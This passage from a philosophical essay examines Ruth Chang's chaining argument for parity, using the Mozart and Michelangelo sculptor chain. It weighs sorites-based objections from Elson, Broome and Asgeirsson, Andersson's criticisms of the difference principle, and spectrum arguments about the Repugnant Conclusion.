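| (1, 1), Talentlessi | 1.00 | 1.00 | Mozart is better |
| (5, 1) | 2.60 | 3.40 | Mozart is better |
| (5, 5) | 5.00 | 5.00 | Mozart is better |
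| (5, 5.1) | 5.06 | 5.04 | Mozart is better |
| (5, 7.6) | 6.56 | 6.04 | Mozart is better |
| (5, 7.7) | 6.62 | 6.08 | Neither is better, and they are not equal |
| (5, 9), Michelangelo | 7.40 | 6.60 | Neither is better, and they are not equal |

For the first eighty steps, up to (5, 5), Mozart is at least as good as the sculptor in both skill and originality, so we don't need to know the weights to see that he is more creative. He is more creative despite a real trade-off only from (5, 5.1) to (5, 7.6), where the sculptor is more skilled but Mozart is far enough ahead in originality to make up for it.

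The first eighty steps therefore do little to support Chang, if we accept Boot's point in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice* that a comparison without a trade-off can't show that trade-offs are possible. But Mozart remains better for another twenty-six steps after (5, 5), so a trade-off does not by itself end comparability. He remains better because the example limits the weight on originality to between 0.4 and 0.6, which assumes that we can balance originality against skill, at least roughly. If any weight between 0 and 1 were admissible, we would be back to the Pareto rule, and Mozart would stop being better as soon as the sculptor reached (5, 5.1). If 0.5 were the only admissible weight, Mozart would stay ahead as far as (5, 8.9) and then tie with Michelangelo.

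The crucial step is from (5, 7.6) to (5, 7.7). At a weight of 0.4, Mozart is 0.04 ahead before this step and 0.02 behind after it. An incomparabilist will say that the sculptor has just stopped being comparable with Mozart, and that the difference principle is therefore false. Chang will say that Mozart was better than the sculptor and is now on a par with him, so they were comparable all along. On her description too, a tiny gain in skill means Mozart is no longer better, but the principle allows this because it only rules out small changes turning comparability into incomparability. The two sides agree about every number in the table, so we can't use the numbers to decide who is right.

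Chang's 1997 *Introduction* does offer a reason for preferring her description. Chang imagines two philosophers, Eunice and Eunice*. Eunice* is slightly more proficient technically and slightly less clear. Some legitimate ways of weighing these qualities favour Eunice and others favour Eunice*, yet the two are so nearly equal in merit that it would be very odd to call them incomparable. In our example, a composer who scored (9.1, 4.9) would be related to Mozart in this way, since he scores 6.58 to Mozart's 6.6 at a weight of 0.4 and 7.42 to Mozart's 7.4 at a weight of 0.6.

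This is a good reason to think that disagreement between admissible weights is not enough to make two things incomparable. Whether it helps with Michelangelo is less clear, because he is four points away from Mozart in each respect. Someone could hold that near-twins are comparable because they are so alike, but that Mozart and Michelangelo are not comparable.

The change comes at exactly 7.7 only because the admissible weights stop at exactly 0.4. If that limit is vague, so is the point at which Mozart stops being better, and the chain resembles the puzzle about how many grains of sand make a heap.

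## Whether the argument depends on vagueness

The puzzle about the heap is called the *sorites paradox*, after the Greek word for "heap". A million grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap surely leaves a heap. But if we keep removing grains, the same reasoning implies that a single grain is a heap. If the chaining argument goes wrong in the same way, it gives no reason to think that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable.

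### The rich man and the sculptors

Elson compares the chaining argument with a sorites about money:

| | The rich man | The sculptors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | Someone with £1 is not rich. | Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi. |
| Small step | If someone with £*k* is not rich, neither is someone with £(*k* + 1). | If Mozart is comparable with one sculptor in the chain, he is comparable with the next. |
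| Repetition | Use the small step 999,999 times. | Use the small step *n* times. |
| Conclusion | Someone with £1,000,000 is not rich. | Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo. |

The argument about the rich man fails because "rich" is *vague*. Some people are clearly rich, some clearly aren't, and others are borderline cases, and no particular pound seems to make the difference. The philosopher Crispin Wright used the word *tolerance* to mean that some changes seem too small to affect whether a vague word applies. The small step in the left-hand column is the claim that "rich" is tolerant of a one-pound change. Most philosophers who work on vagueness reject such principles, even though they sound true.

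Not every argument of this form is faulty. Chang points out that mathematical induction has the same form. Zero is a natural number, and if *N* is a natural number then so is *N* + 1, so 1, 2, 3 and so on are natural numbers too. We can repeat this step as often as we like because "natural number" has no borderline cases. Elson accepts the point, but he thinks the chaining argument's resemblance to a sorites puts the burden on Chang to show that it is more like induction than like the argument about the rich man.

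### Where the vagueness might lie

Vagueness could undermine Chang's claim that none of the three usual relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo. Broome defends the view that hard cases are vague, so that one of the three relations does hold, but it is indeterminate which. Elson calls this view *semantic indeterminism*. If it is right, Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the chain and the difference principle is true, but we don't need a fourth relation to explain why.

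Alternatively, the vague word might be "comparable". The difference principle would then be like the premise about the extra pound, and we couldn't rely on it all the way up to Michelangelo. Chang herself imagines an opponent who says that Mozart is definitely comparable with Talentlessi, but that it is indeterminate where in the chain comparability begins. But most of her defence concerns the other possibility, that hard cases are borderline cases.

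### Whether hard cases are borderline cases

Chang begins with a quick argument that "comparable" is not vague. Vague adjectives such as "red", "round" and "bald" apply in degrees, but "comparable" does not. Although one thing can be much better than another, one pair of things can't be more comparable than another pair. Chang admits that this may not settle the matter, and she is right to be cautious, because a word may be vague even if it doesn't apply in degrees. One person can't be more dead than another, but there may be no exact moment at which a dying person becomes dead.

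Chang next argues that hard cases strike us differently from borderline cases. Herbert is a borderline case of baldness, and we are as willing to call him bald as not bald. Now suppose a committee has carefully studied the writings of two philosophers, again called Aye and Bea, and concludes that Aye is not more talented than Bea. Its members are not also inclined to say that Aye *is* more talented. She thinks this difference is good evidence that hard cases are not borderline cases.

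This is weaker evidence than it seems, because "bald" describes one person and "more talented than" relates two. Chang reports that Ryan Wasserman objected along these lines in 2004, in an endnote to her later chapter *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* in Andersson and Herlitz's collection. A fairer comparison might be with two men, one with less hair overall and the other with a larger bald patch. It may be vague which of them is balder, and someone looking at them could well feel much as the committee does. Chang replies that she sees no difference in how vagueness strikes us in the two kinds of predicate. In 2002 she had allowed that the force of this argument might not be clear, and she relied more on a third argument.

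For the third argument, Chang imagines that Jack has to sort things into two piles, according to whether a given description is true or false of them. He knows all the relevant facts, is in no hurry, and gets no prize for sorting one way or the other. When he comes to Herbert, he knows how many hairs Herbert has, how thick they are and where they grow. He still has to choose a pile, and he may as well flip a coin. If another player, Jill, puts Herbert in the other pile, she and Jack don't really disagree, because each has just made an arbitrary decision about a borderline case.

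Then Jack has to decide whether Mozart is more creative than Michelangelo. If he and Jill put the pair in different piles, they do disagree, and each can give reasons. A coin flip would not settle who was right. Chang calls this open question a *resolutional remainder* and says that borderline cases don't have one.

The contrast is clearest in moral cases. Suppose Jack and Jill disagree about whether keeping a particular promise is morally better than making many people very happy. They can't settle this by flipping a coin, or by inventing a new word, "schmorally better", that clearly applies to one of the acts. Chang doesn't think this is only because the stakes are high. Her later chapter gives the example of a primary school teacher comparing two very different finger paintings. Hardly anything depends on which is more beautiful, but the question of how they compare is still open even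 if the teacher arbitrarily declares that Timmy's is more beautiful than Tommy's.

One could reply that each way of weighing originality against skill just makes "more creative" precise in a different way. Jack could then choose a weighting arbitrarily, as he might choose an exact number of hairs for "bald". Chang answers that people can also have good reasons to disagree about the weights. Whether originality matters more than clarity in philosophy, for instance, is a question about philosophy and not just about how to use a word. She does think some questions about creativity can be settled by stipulation. If Jack counts fame during an artist's lifetime towards creativity and Jill doesn't, they could agree to use two different words.

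A more serious objection is that evaluative words may be vague in a way that a coin flip can't resolve. W. B. Gallie called some concepts *essentially contested*, meaning that people can always argue about how to apply them. Perhaps "more creative" is both essentially contested and vague. Chang responds that existing accounts of vagueness all allow us to settle borderline cases arbitrarily, so anyone who denies this for evaluative words has to describe a new kind of vagueness.

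According to Asgeirsson's *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, several writers on moral vagueness hold that we can't resolve a moral borderline case just by choosing to use our words differently. They think we need reasons, so they locate the vagueness in the world instead of in language. If they are right, a borderline case of generosity could also have a resolutional remainder, so finding one in the case of Mozart and Michelangelo would not rule out vagueness.

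Chang's later chapter extends her argument to vagueness in the world. It may be indeterminate whether a water droplet is part of a cloud, but she thinks we could still settle this arbitrarily. She adds that if vagueness can't be settled this way when values are involved, it no longer helps explain why hard cases are hard. This seems too quick, because vagueness could still explain why no answer is definitely correct, even if we aren't entitled to choose one arbitrarily.

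### Changing your mind at a cost

Broome and Chang also draw opposite conclusions from a puzzle about choice. In Broome's chapter of the same collection, *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Sartre's student can either stay with his mother or travel to Britain by a fairly safe route, and he decides to stay. By the next day the safe route has closed. He is offered a more dangerous one and decides to go. He never chooses an option that is definitely worse than the alternative he has at the time, but he ends up with the dangerous journey when he could have had the safe one, which was definitely better.

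Broome argues that if none of the three usual relations holds between staying and either journey, each choice is permissible, so the student may have done nothing wrong. But if it is only vague whether staying is better, the student must have made a mistake, though we can't say which choice it was. Suppose we make "better" precise in any way that ranks all three options. If staying is better than the dangerous journey, the second choice was wrong. If it isn't, staying must be worse than the safe journey, and the first choice was wrong. Broome thinks this is the right result and counts it in favour of vagueness.

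Chang thinks this is the wrong result. She describes someone who chooses a career in interior design over one in banking, then switches to the same banking job without its annual bonus. Chang calls this loss *normative leakage* and thinks accepting it can be perfectly rational. In her view, hard choices allow us to change direction in life, even at some loss, and an account that always treats doing so as a mistake is wrong about hard choices.

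Broome allows that the student may reasonably regret having stayed and decide to leave on the second day, in which case the mistake may lie mostly in the first choice. So he and Chang can both accept the change of mind, but they disagree about whether it shows that one of the choices was a mistake. Intuitions about such cases don't seem clear enough to decide whether hard cases are vague. If Broome is right, though, the chaining argument supports only comparability, and Chang can't infer parity from it.

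### A zone with blurred edges

Elson grants, for the sake of argument, that hard cases are not borderline cases, but he thinks the chaining argument could still be a sorites. Chang assumes that if "comparable with Mozart" is vague, then it must be vague which of the three usual relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo. Elson describes a view on which "comparable with Mozart" is vague but it is not vague which of those relations holds.

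On this view, sculptors near Talentlessi are definitely worse than Mozart, and therefore comparable with him. Michelangelo and the sculptors near him are definitely incomparable with Mozart, since they are not better, not worse and not equally good. Between these two groups are sculptors for whom it is unclear whether they are still worse than Mozart or already incomparable with him. Elson calls this *Fuzzy Hard Incomparabilism*. There is no exact number of improvements that takes a sculptor out of the range of comparison, just as there is no exact number of pounds that makes a poor person rich. (In the weights example, if the lowest admissible weight were vague between 0.35 and 0.45, the unclear cases would have a skill of roughly 7.2 to 8.2, well short of Michelangelo's 9.)

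Showing that Mozart and Michelangelo are not a borderline case does not rule this out. Elson compares it to defending the argument about the rich man by showing that being rich is not the same as being a borderline case of something else, which is true but irrelevant. A person with £1 million is definitely rich, and the argument still fails because it is unclear where being rich begins.

Elson's view also explains why the difference principle is so appealing. Chang relies mainly on how hard it is to believe that the principle is false, but it is just as hard to believe that £1 could make someone rich. If comparability were vague, we would expect the difference principle to seem true even though it was false. Elson says this is not decisive, since explaining why we believe something doesn't show that the belief is false. But the explanation does weaken Chang's case, because the principle would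 be just as appealing whichever view was correct.

### Chang's replies

Chang's 2002 article contains a good argument about Mozart and Michelangelo, but it doesn't apply to Elson's borderline cases. Suppose it is definitely false that any of the three usual relations holds between two items. If the items were still a borderline case of "comparable", there would have to be some further relation that might hold between them, and admitting this would mean admitting the possibility of parity. Elson's cases are further down the chain, where it is unclear whether the sculptor is still worse than Mozart. "Worse" is one of the three usual relations, so we don't need a fourth to explain what is unclear.

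In an endnote to *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang replies that Elson's argument depends entirely on the idea that "comparable" could be vague even if "better", "worse" and "equally good" were not. She grants that this is logically possible but finds it implausible. To be comparable is to stand in one of a certain range of relations, so if comparability is vague, at least one of those relations should be vague too.

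Elson can agree with this. He places the borderline sculptors between those who are incomparable with Mozart and those who are *worse* than Mozart, so on his view "worse than Mozart" is vague as well. He denies only that Michelangelo is a borderline case of it. Chang's endnote therefore doesn't answer the view Elson describes.

The two main arguments of her chapter don't answer it either. An incomparabilist can agree that a coin flip doesn't settle whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, because on this view he definitely wasn't. The incomparabilist can also agree that someone who leaves banking and returns on worse terms may have made no mistake. As Broome argues, this is possible whenever the three usual relations definitely fail, which they do in cases of both incomparability and parity.

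Chang could try to argue that there is an exact point at which sculptors stop being worse than Mozart. She notes that a comparison can be exact even when the corresponding property is vague, as with "longer than" and "long". But creativity seems less exact than length, and Chang herself finds it hard to believe that there is always a precise truth about whether one more dollar of salary would make one career better than a very different one.

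Chang also says that vagueness is most plausible when we have to draw a line among very similar things. If we add Chanel No. 5 to a pile of excrement one drop at a time, it will eventually stop smelling disgusting, but the choice of which drop makes the difference is arbitrary. A chain of sculptors, each almost identical to the last, looks like another series of this kind. On Chang's own view, the sculptors go from being worse than Mozart to being on a par with him somewhere along the chain. If she allows that this change has no exact location, an incomparabilist can say the same about the change from worse to incomparable.

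### Broome's case against blurred edges

A principle that Broome once defended would cause more trouble for Elson. Broome's chapter distinguishes *soft* incommensurateness, which is vagueness, from *hard* incommensurateness, in which all three usual relations definitely fail. Elson's view combines a hard zone around Michelangelo with vagueness at its edges. Broome's *collapsing principle* rules out this combination. Applied to creativity, it says:

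> If X is definitely not more creative than Y, but it is not definite that Y is not more creative than X, then Y is definitely more creative than X.

A sculptor on the blurred edge is definitely not more creative than Mozart, but Mozart may be more creative than he is. The principle therefore implies that Mozart is definitely more creative, so the sculptor is not on the edge. The same would be true of every other sculptor on the edge. The principle would also prevent Chang from combining parity with a blurred edge, because the same reasoning would apply to a sculptor on the border between being less creative than Mozart and being on a par with him.

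Broome has since accepted a counterexample from Elson. For Elson's holidays, any large country is better than any country that isn't large, but size makes no other difference. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but France might be better than Ireland. The collapsing principle then implies that France is definitely better, which requires France to be definitely large. By the same reasoning, China is definitely better than France, which requires France to be definitely not large. These results contradict each other, so the principle can't be true in general.

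Broome considers the example sound but highly contrived, and thinks the principle may hold in ordinary cases. He has another reason for doubting that hard zones exist. As we make one item better, its standing relative to a fixed item should improve steadily. Vagueness allows for this, because a better item counts as better than the fixed one on more of the ways of making "better" precise. In a hard zone, the three relations fail for every item, so making an item better seems not to improve its standing. Broome admits that these considerations are inconclusive. They count equally against Chang and against Elson's incomparabilist, since both believe that the three relations can definitely fail.

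### A zone with a sharp edge

An incomparabilist might accept a sharp boundary instead. Then, for some number *k*, the sculptor with *k* improvements would be worse than Mozart, and the sculptor with *k* + 1 would be incomparable with him. "Comparable with Mozart" would not be vague, so the chaining argument would not be a sorites, and Elson agrees that it would be valid.

He thinks it would also be useless, because the difference principle implies that there is no such *k*. Someone who believes in a sharp edge will reject the principle as soon as they hear it. If Chang has some independent reason for the principle, that reason already refutes the sharp edge, so the chain of sculptors is redundant.

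This slightly understates what the chain shows. Someone who has only thought about Mozart and Michelangelo may not have noticed that calling them incomparable requires an edge somewhere along the chain. If they find a sharp edge incredible, they have a reason to reconsider, but they could decide that the edge is blurred instead of accepting that the two artists are comparable.

### Whether each step has its own support

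Asgeirsson reaches a similar verdict by asking what reason we have to accept each step. He compares Chang's argument with Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer. In the puzzle, a person wears a device that delivers an electric shock, with settings from 0 to 1,000. The difference between neighbouring settings is too small to feel, and the person receives $10,000 each time they turn the device up by one. Every increase seems worth accepting, but at 1,000 the person would gladly return all the money to go back to 0.

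This also looks like a sorites, and Elson has argued that it is one. Asgeirsson disagrees, because we can assess each offer separately. For example, at setting 600 the next step still brings $10,000 and no noticeable increase in pain, and we can see this without relying on what we said about setting 599. The chain of sculptors is different, because our independent evidence runs out. We know without any principle that Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi and with slightly better sculptors, because he is clearly more creative than they are. This evidence weakens as we approach Michelangelo, and eventually the only reason to think Mozart is comparable with the next sculptor is that he was comparable with the last one.

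Asgeirsson connects this with an unusual logic developed by Elia Zardini, in which each step of a sorites is valid but a chain of many steps may not be. If we have independent reasons to accept some premises, we have reason to accept what follows directly from them, but we don't automatically have reason to accept what follows from those conclusions. Asgeirsson concludes that on this account the chaining argument fails for the same reason as the sorites, although he leaves open whether it is itself a sorites.

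Few people will want to change their logic to avoid parity, and they can reject the difference principle instead. Asgeirsson's question about the support for each step is useful either way. Chang could answer that we can see directly that Mozart is comparable with sculptors nearly as good as Michelangelo. She says in her later chapter that we can surely compare very different careers and lives. But if we can see this directly, we don't need a chain. The chain also won't persuade people who doubt that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo, because they will have the same doubt about the sculptors just below him.

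### What Elson concedes

Elson does not claim to have shown that parity is false, or even that the chaining argument is definitely a sorites. We know that the argument about the rich man goes wrong because someone with £1 million is obviously rich. To show the same about the chaining argument, he would need to say that Mozart and Michelangelo are obviously not comparable, which is the point in dispute.

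Elson objects that the argument may not persuade the people Chang is trying to convince, those who believe in incomparability. They can accept that the difference principle seems true but explain its appeal by vagueness. Elson allows that some other argument might refute the Trichotomy Thesis and, together with Chang's arguments against ignorance and vagueness, establish that parity exists. But he doubts that any argument built from small steps could do so.

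## Whether the difference principle assumes or proves too much

Even if the chaining argument is not a sorites, it still depends on the difference principle. Chang defends the principle by saying that she finds it very hard to believe that slightly changing one aspect of a career in hang gliding could determine whether it is comparable with a career in corporate law. She also appeals to her view that incomparable items have no evaluative difference between them, "not even a zero difference". It would be strange if a slightly higher salary could replace an evaluative difference with nothing at all.

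This second thought adds to the bare intuition. Vagueness might explain why we can't believe that any particular small step matters, as Elson suggests, but Chang is also making a point about the *kind* of change the step would have to produce.

### Andersson's objections

Andersson argued in 2016 that Chang begs the question by assuming the difference principle, and that the principle leaves very little room for incomparability. Andersson's doctoral thesis, *How It All Relates* (2017), gives the argument in full.

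He first questions the intuition behind the principle. It seemed to cover every case, but Chang admits that the principle fails under the Pareto rule, so the intuition was wrong about some cases and gave no warning of it. Chang also allows that a small raise in salary can bring a new value with it, such as the lawyer's social position. Andersson asks why, in that case, a small change couldn't bring incomparability. (The two are not quite alike, because we understand how money leads to social position. We would need a similar explanation of how a small change leads to incomparability.)

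His main objection combines the principle with a general claim about differences:

1. A small change in one respect cannot turn comparability into incomparability, except under something like the Pareto rule.
2. The difference between any two items consists of a finite number of small differences, each in one respect.

Everything is comparable with itself, so we can start with Mozart and an exact copy of him, then change the copy in small steps until he is someone else. By the first claim, Mozart is comparable with whoever we end up with. In the weights example, forty steps of 0.1 would lower the copy's originality from 9 to 5, and forty more would raise his skill from 5 to 9, which gives him Michelangelo's scores. We reach Chang's conclusion without Talentlessi or any easy comparison.

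Chang could object that she originally stated the principle only for items that are evaluatively very different, and Mozart is not very different from a slightly less original Mozart. Andersson drops this restriction on purpose, because he thinks that if small changes can't produce incomparability between very different items, they surely can't produce it between similar ones. This seems right.

She could also object that no series of small changes in one respect leads from Mozart to Michelangelo, because neighbours in such a series must share all their contributory values, and at some point the copy would have to give up music or take up sculpture. But Andersson could use Chang's own remedy for new values, starting with a Mozart who also carves a little, badly, and ending with a Michelangelo who also plays the harpsichord a little, badly. If the original pair was a hard case, this pair should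 be one too.

Andersson's shortcut probably works, but it doesn't quite show that Chang begs the question. The premises of any valid argument entail its conclusion, sometimes in only a few steps. Chang would be begging the question if people had reason to accept the difference principle only when they already thought that Mozart and Michelangelo were comparable. But someone who has never thought about the two artists could still find the principle plausible.

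The shortcut is better evidence that the principle proves too much. If both of Andersson's claims are true, incomparability can arise only from rules like the Pareto rule, or perhaps between things of entirely different categories. He suggests that this limit may seem ad hoc. Chang might accept it, since she expects to find incomparability just where we can't balance one respect against another. But philosophers who think that hard cases are often incomparable can hardly treat the principle as common ground, because it comes close to denying their whole view. (Andersson is not one of them. He thinks that ignorance and vagueness can explain hard cases without either incomparability or parity.)

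Andersson also argues that even if we reject his claim about differences in general, Chang still needs a particular sculptor who is both worse than Mozart and separated from Michelangelo only by small steps. If we just imagine a terrible sculptor, he is clearly worse than Mozart, but we don't know that small steps connect him with Michelangelo. Making Michelangelo gradually worse guarantees the small steps, but Andersson says we can then no longer assume that the resulting sculptor is worse than Mozart.

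This is less convincing. We can choose how far to continue, and if we take away nearly all of Michelangelo's originality and skill, we know that we are left with a very bad sculptor. Doubting that Mozart was more creative than this man would mean doubting nominal-notable comparisons in general, but Andersson himself says that a very bad sculptor can be less creative than an excellent composer.

### The same chain with "better than"

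One way to test the difference principle is to substitute "more creative than" for "comparable with" throughout the chain. Mozart was more creative than Talentlessi. If no small improvement in a sculptor could stop Mozart from being more creative than that sculptor, then Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, which contradicts the first step of the chaining argument.

We could also start with an imaginary sculptor who scores (9, 9) and is therefore more creative than Mozart, at (9, 5). If we lower his originality in small steps to 5, he becomes Michelangelo, and the same reasoning implies that Michelangelo was more creative than Mozart. The original chain implies the opposite, and the two conclusions can't both be true. So small changes don't always preserve "more creative than", and some small step in the original chain must end Mozart's superiority. In the weights example, it is the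 step from (5, 7.6) to (5, 7.7).

Chang has to accept this, and other things she says imply it. She thinks one more dollar of salary can't change a career from worse than a very different career to better than it, but she agrees that enough dollars can. There must therefore be salaries in between at which the career is neither worse nor better, and, unless the boundary is vague, one particular dollar at which it stops being worse.

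On her view, a small step can turn "better" into "on a par", but it can't turn "comparable" into "incomparable". The step is equally small in both cases, so we need some reason for treating the two changes differently.

Suppose Ann is taller than her son Ben, and Ben grows a millimetre at a time. Eventually Ann will no longer be taller, but no amount of growth will make the two incomparable in height, because another relation takes the place of "taller than" when it stops holding. So it isn't suspicious to say that small steps can end a particular relation but not comparability itself.

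Chang can describe the sculptors in the same way. In a passage that Andersson quotes, she distinguishes the magnitude of an evaluative difference from its direction, or bias. If one item is better, the difference is nonzero and biased towards it, whereas if two items are on a par, the difference is nonzero but unbiased. The step from (5, 7.6) to (5, 7.7) would then remove only the bias towards Mozart. If the step made the two incomparable, it would remove the difference altogether, which is a much more drastic change.

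This seems to be the best reply available, and it shows that Chang's position is coherent, but it is less effective as an argument for the principle. We know that "equally tall" can apply when Ann stops being taller than Ben. But Chang and the incomparabilist disagree about whether any positive relation holds when Mozart stops being more creative than the sculptor. An incomparabilist will say that the evaluative difference between them existed only because Mozart was better, so it disappears when he no longer is.

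The disagreement comes down to three claims that can't all be true:

- A small step in the chain takes Mozart from being more creative than the sculptor to being neither more creative, less creative nor equally creative.
- Comparable items are always related as better, worse or equally good.
- No small step in the chain can end comparability.

Chang rejects the Trichotomy Thesis and the incomparabilist rejects the difference principle, so the choice between them depends on which claim is more credible. The test with "better than" weakens the case for the difference principle. It shows that "this step is too small to matter" is a bad reason to accept the principle, because the same reason would support a principle about "better than" that everyone in the debate has to reject. Chang's point about the kind of change is still a reason to accept the difference principle, but it will mainly persuade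 people who already expect another relation to hold instead. That is probably the fairest way to put Andersson's complaint.

### Whether every hard case could be like the Pareto rule

An incomparabilist who escapes the difference principle by claiming that every hard case falls under Chang's exception for the Pareto rule would also have to give up comparisons that seem clear. Mozart would no longer be more creative than a sculptor who was four points less original and a tenth of a point more skilled. A thoroughly unreliable train would no longer be a less relaxing way to travel than a car, just because its passengers avoid traffic.

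Andersson gives further reasons for thinking that incomparability of this kind is artificial. He reports Broome's observation that "taller" is the comparative of "tall", but no adjective seems to have "Pareto-better" as its comparative. The nearest is "good", whose comparative is "better". So "Pareto-better" may be only a fragment of "better". Andersson adds that one thing can be better than another without being Pareto-better, so we can't conclude that two things are incomparable in value because the Pareto rule fails to rank them.

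A more moderate incomparabilist would say that we can balance originality against skill only roughly, and that comparability ends where we can no longer reach a verdict this way. The weights example is a simple model of that view and avoids the absurd results of the Pareto rule.

But it doesn't fall under Chang's exception, which covers only cases where we can't balance the respects at all. The moderate incomparabilist has to say that the difference principle is false even where balancing is possible. This position is consistent, but it needs its own defence.

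### Steps that trade one good for another

Small steps also cause trouble in population ethics, which is partly about how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) made the problem famous, begins with a large population whose members all have excellent lives. A much larger population whose lives are very slightly less good seems better. A still larger population whose lives are slightly less good again seems better than that, and so on.

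If every step is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, then an enormous population of people with lives barely worth living would be better than the population we started with. Parfit called this the *Repugnant Conclusion*. Theron Pummer, in *Sorites on What Matters*, calls arguments of this type *spectrum arguments*. Others concern, for example, the intensity and duration of pain.

Spectrum arguments resemble the chain of sculptors, but there are important differences:

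| | The sculptors | The populations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What changes at each step | One respect improves slightly | Quality of life falls slightly and the number of people rises greatly |
| What we compare | Each sculptor with Mozart | Each population with the one before it |
| What connects the steps | The difference principle | The transitivity of "better than" |
| Conclusion | Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable | The last population is better than the first |

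In *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang uses parity to block the argument. She thinks the sequence of populations from A to Z has a zone somewhere in the middle where at least one population is on a par with its predecessor rather than better than it. If Q is on a par with P, for example, the series of improvements has a gap, so we can't use transitivity to infer that Z is better than A. Nor do we have to conclude that Z is on a par with A, because parity is not transitive. Chang allows that the edges of the zone may be indeterminate or unknown.

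She has to explain why P and Q are on a par rather than incomparable, and for this she uses the difference principle again. The steps in the series change two things at once, so the principle doesn't apply to them directly. Chang therefore splits the step from P to Q into two changes. Here is her argument with some invented numbers for well-being:

| Population | Number of people | Well-being of each |
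| --- | --- | --- |
| P | 10 million | 50 |
| P+ | 20 million | 50 |
| Q | 20 million | 49 |

P+ is better than P, and therefore comparable with it, because it has more people who are just as well off. (Chang sets aside complications about how the two factors might interact.) Q differs from P+ only in that everyone's well-being is slightly lower. By the difference principle, this small change can't make Q incomparable with P, so P and Q are comparable.

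Unlike Mozart and Michelangelo, P and Q are not very different kinds of thing, and Chang's wording of the principle here no longer restricts it to items that are evaluatively very different. Her wording is now almost identical to Andersson's and supports his decision to drop the restriction. In a footnote, Chang adds that the principle does not entail completeness. That is right if completeness means that one of the three usual relations holds between every two items, since the principle leaves room for parity.

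Chang also has a new argument for the principle. If P and Q were incomparable, the series would have a very odd pattern. Each population would be better than the last, then neighbouring populations would be incomparable for a while, and then each might be better than the last again. Yet every step combines a small loss in quality with a large gain in numbers.

Parity also makes the pattern odd. On Chang's own solution, the steps are improvements at first, stop being improvements in the zone, and may become improvements again afterwards. She replies, in effect, that incomparability is a bigger break than we need, and calls it "overkill". Her reply repeats the earlier point that losing comparability is more drastic than losing betterness.

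Chang has a practical reason for thinking so. She says that if P and Q were incomparable, a god deciding which of these populations to create would have to choose one without any rational guidance. If this is right, incomparability is a drastic change. But her argument depends on her view that we can justify a choice only between comparable options. Sen holds instead that we may choose any option if no alternative is better. On his view, the god may create either population, and a small step has merely added a second permissible option. A small step from "better" to "on a par" could have the same effect.

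### Whether spectrum arguments are a kind of sorites

A popular alternative is to treat spectrum arguments as versions of the sorites, the argument about the heap, and so as sharing its flaw. Parfit rejected this because each step in a sorites supposedly makes no difference, whereas each step in his argument is supposed to make things better.

Pummer thinks this reply is too quick, because we can rewrite the spectrum argument so that it looks much more like a sorites. Let X be a population of ten billion people with a very high quality of life. The rewritten argument has two main premises:

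- Some larger population with the same quality of life is better than X.
- If some population at a given quality of life is better than X, then some population at a slightly lower quality of life is also better than X.

We can repeat the second premise until we reach a population that is better than X but whose members have lives barely worth living. This version compares everything with one fixed item, as the chaining argument compares every sculptor with Mozart. It also resembles the chain with "better than", except that we may add as many people as we like at each step to make up for the loss in quality.

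Pummer still denies that the correct response to spectrum arguments must match the correct response to a sorites. He constructs a sorites about which piles of sand are "heapier", where each pile is slightly flatter than the last but contains many more grains. At some point it may be unclear whether a pile is heapier than the original. But once we know the number and arrangement of the grains, he says, "heapier" and "not heapier" are just two ways of describing the same pile. He thinks "better" and "not better" instead correspond to two ways things could be, even if it is indeterminate which is the case.

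Pummer's other argument concerns what he calls *hypersensitivity*, where a slight difference of one sort makes a radical difference of another sort. It would be hypersensitive, for example, if one extra mild swear word made the difference between deserving heaven and deserving hell. He argues that we get hypersensitivity if we deny that a large enough gain in numbers can always make up for a slight loss in quality.

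Chang's solution faces a problem. She rules out P and Q being *equally* good because adding a few more people to Q would then make it better than P and restart the argument. But if P and Q are on a par, adding enough people might also make Q better than P. To block every version of the series, there has to be some point at which no number of extra people would be enough.

Suppose that point comes between well-being levels of 50 and 49. Ten billion people at 50 would be vastly better than P, which has ten million people at 50, but ten billion people at 49 would not be better than P. Lowering each person's well-being by one unit would eliminate an enormous advantage. Pummer explicitly counts being on a par as a way of not being better, so his argument applies to parity too.

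One might object that a loss of one point for ten billion people is not slight. Pummer answers this by dividing each step into smaller ones. In each, one person moves to the lower level and many extra people come into existence at that level. If the whole step can't be an improvement, then at least one of the smaller steps can't be either, and in that step one person's slight loss outweighs or cancels the value of any number of extra lives.

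The argument assumes that a radically larger population with the same positive quality of life is radically better, which Pummer admits is controversial. Someone who denies this can accept Chang's solution more easily. But Pummer points to a parallel series involving lives full of suffering, where it is harder to deny that vastly more such lives would be vastly worse. He concludes that the ways of avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion are less plausible than most of us would like to believe.

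The sculptor case is less troubling in this respect. In the weights example, Mozart's lead at a weight of 0.4 shrinks a little with each gain in the sculptor's skill, until it is only 0.04 at (5, 7.6). The next small step, which ends his superiority, overcomes only a small advantage at that weight. So Chang can accept that small steps end betterness in the chaining argument without accepting hypersensitivity, even if her solution to Parfit's problem has greater drawbacks.

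An incomparabilist might try to use this gradual decline to show that losing comparability isn't so drastic either. Pummer mentions a harmless example of a sharp change from geometry. Two parallel lines never meet, but if we tilt one of them by a single degree, they meet somewhere. This isn't mysterious, because whether the lines are parallel just consists in the angles they make with a third line that crosses them. Perhaps whether Mozart is comparable with a sculptor similarly just consists in whether all the admissible weights yield the same ranking of the two. A tiny gain in skill could then end comparability by making the rankings differ.

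This would answer Chang's question about how a small change could leave no evaluative difference at all. But agreement between weights can't fully account for comparability, as the case of Eunice and Eunice*, the two philosophers of nearly equal merit, showed. The incomparabilist needs an account on which the two philosophers are comparable but Mozart and Michelangelo are not.

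## How the chain combines with the small-improvement argument

The chaining argument leaves open whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. To conclude that they were on a par, Chang also has to show that neither was more creative than the other and that they were not equally creative. She does this with the small-improvement argument, which also relies on small changes. Other philosophers used that argument before she did, including some who don't believe in parity.

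### Improving one option slightly

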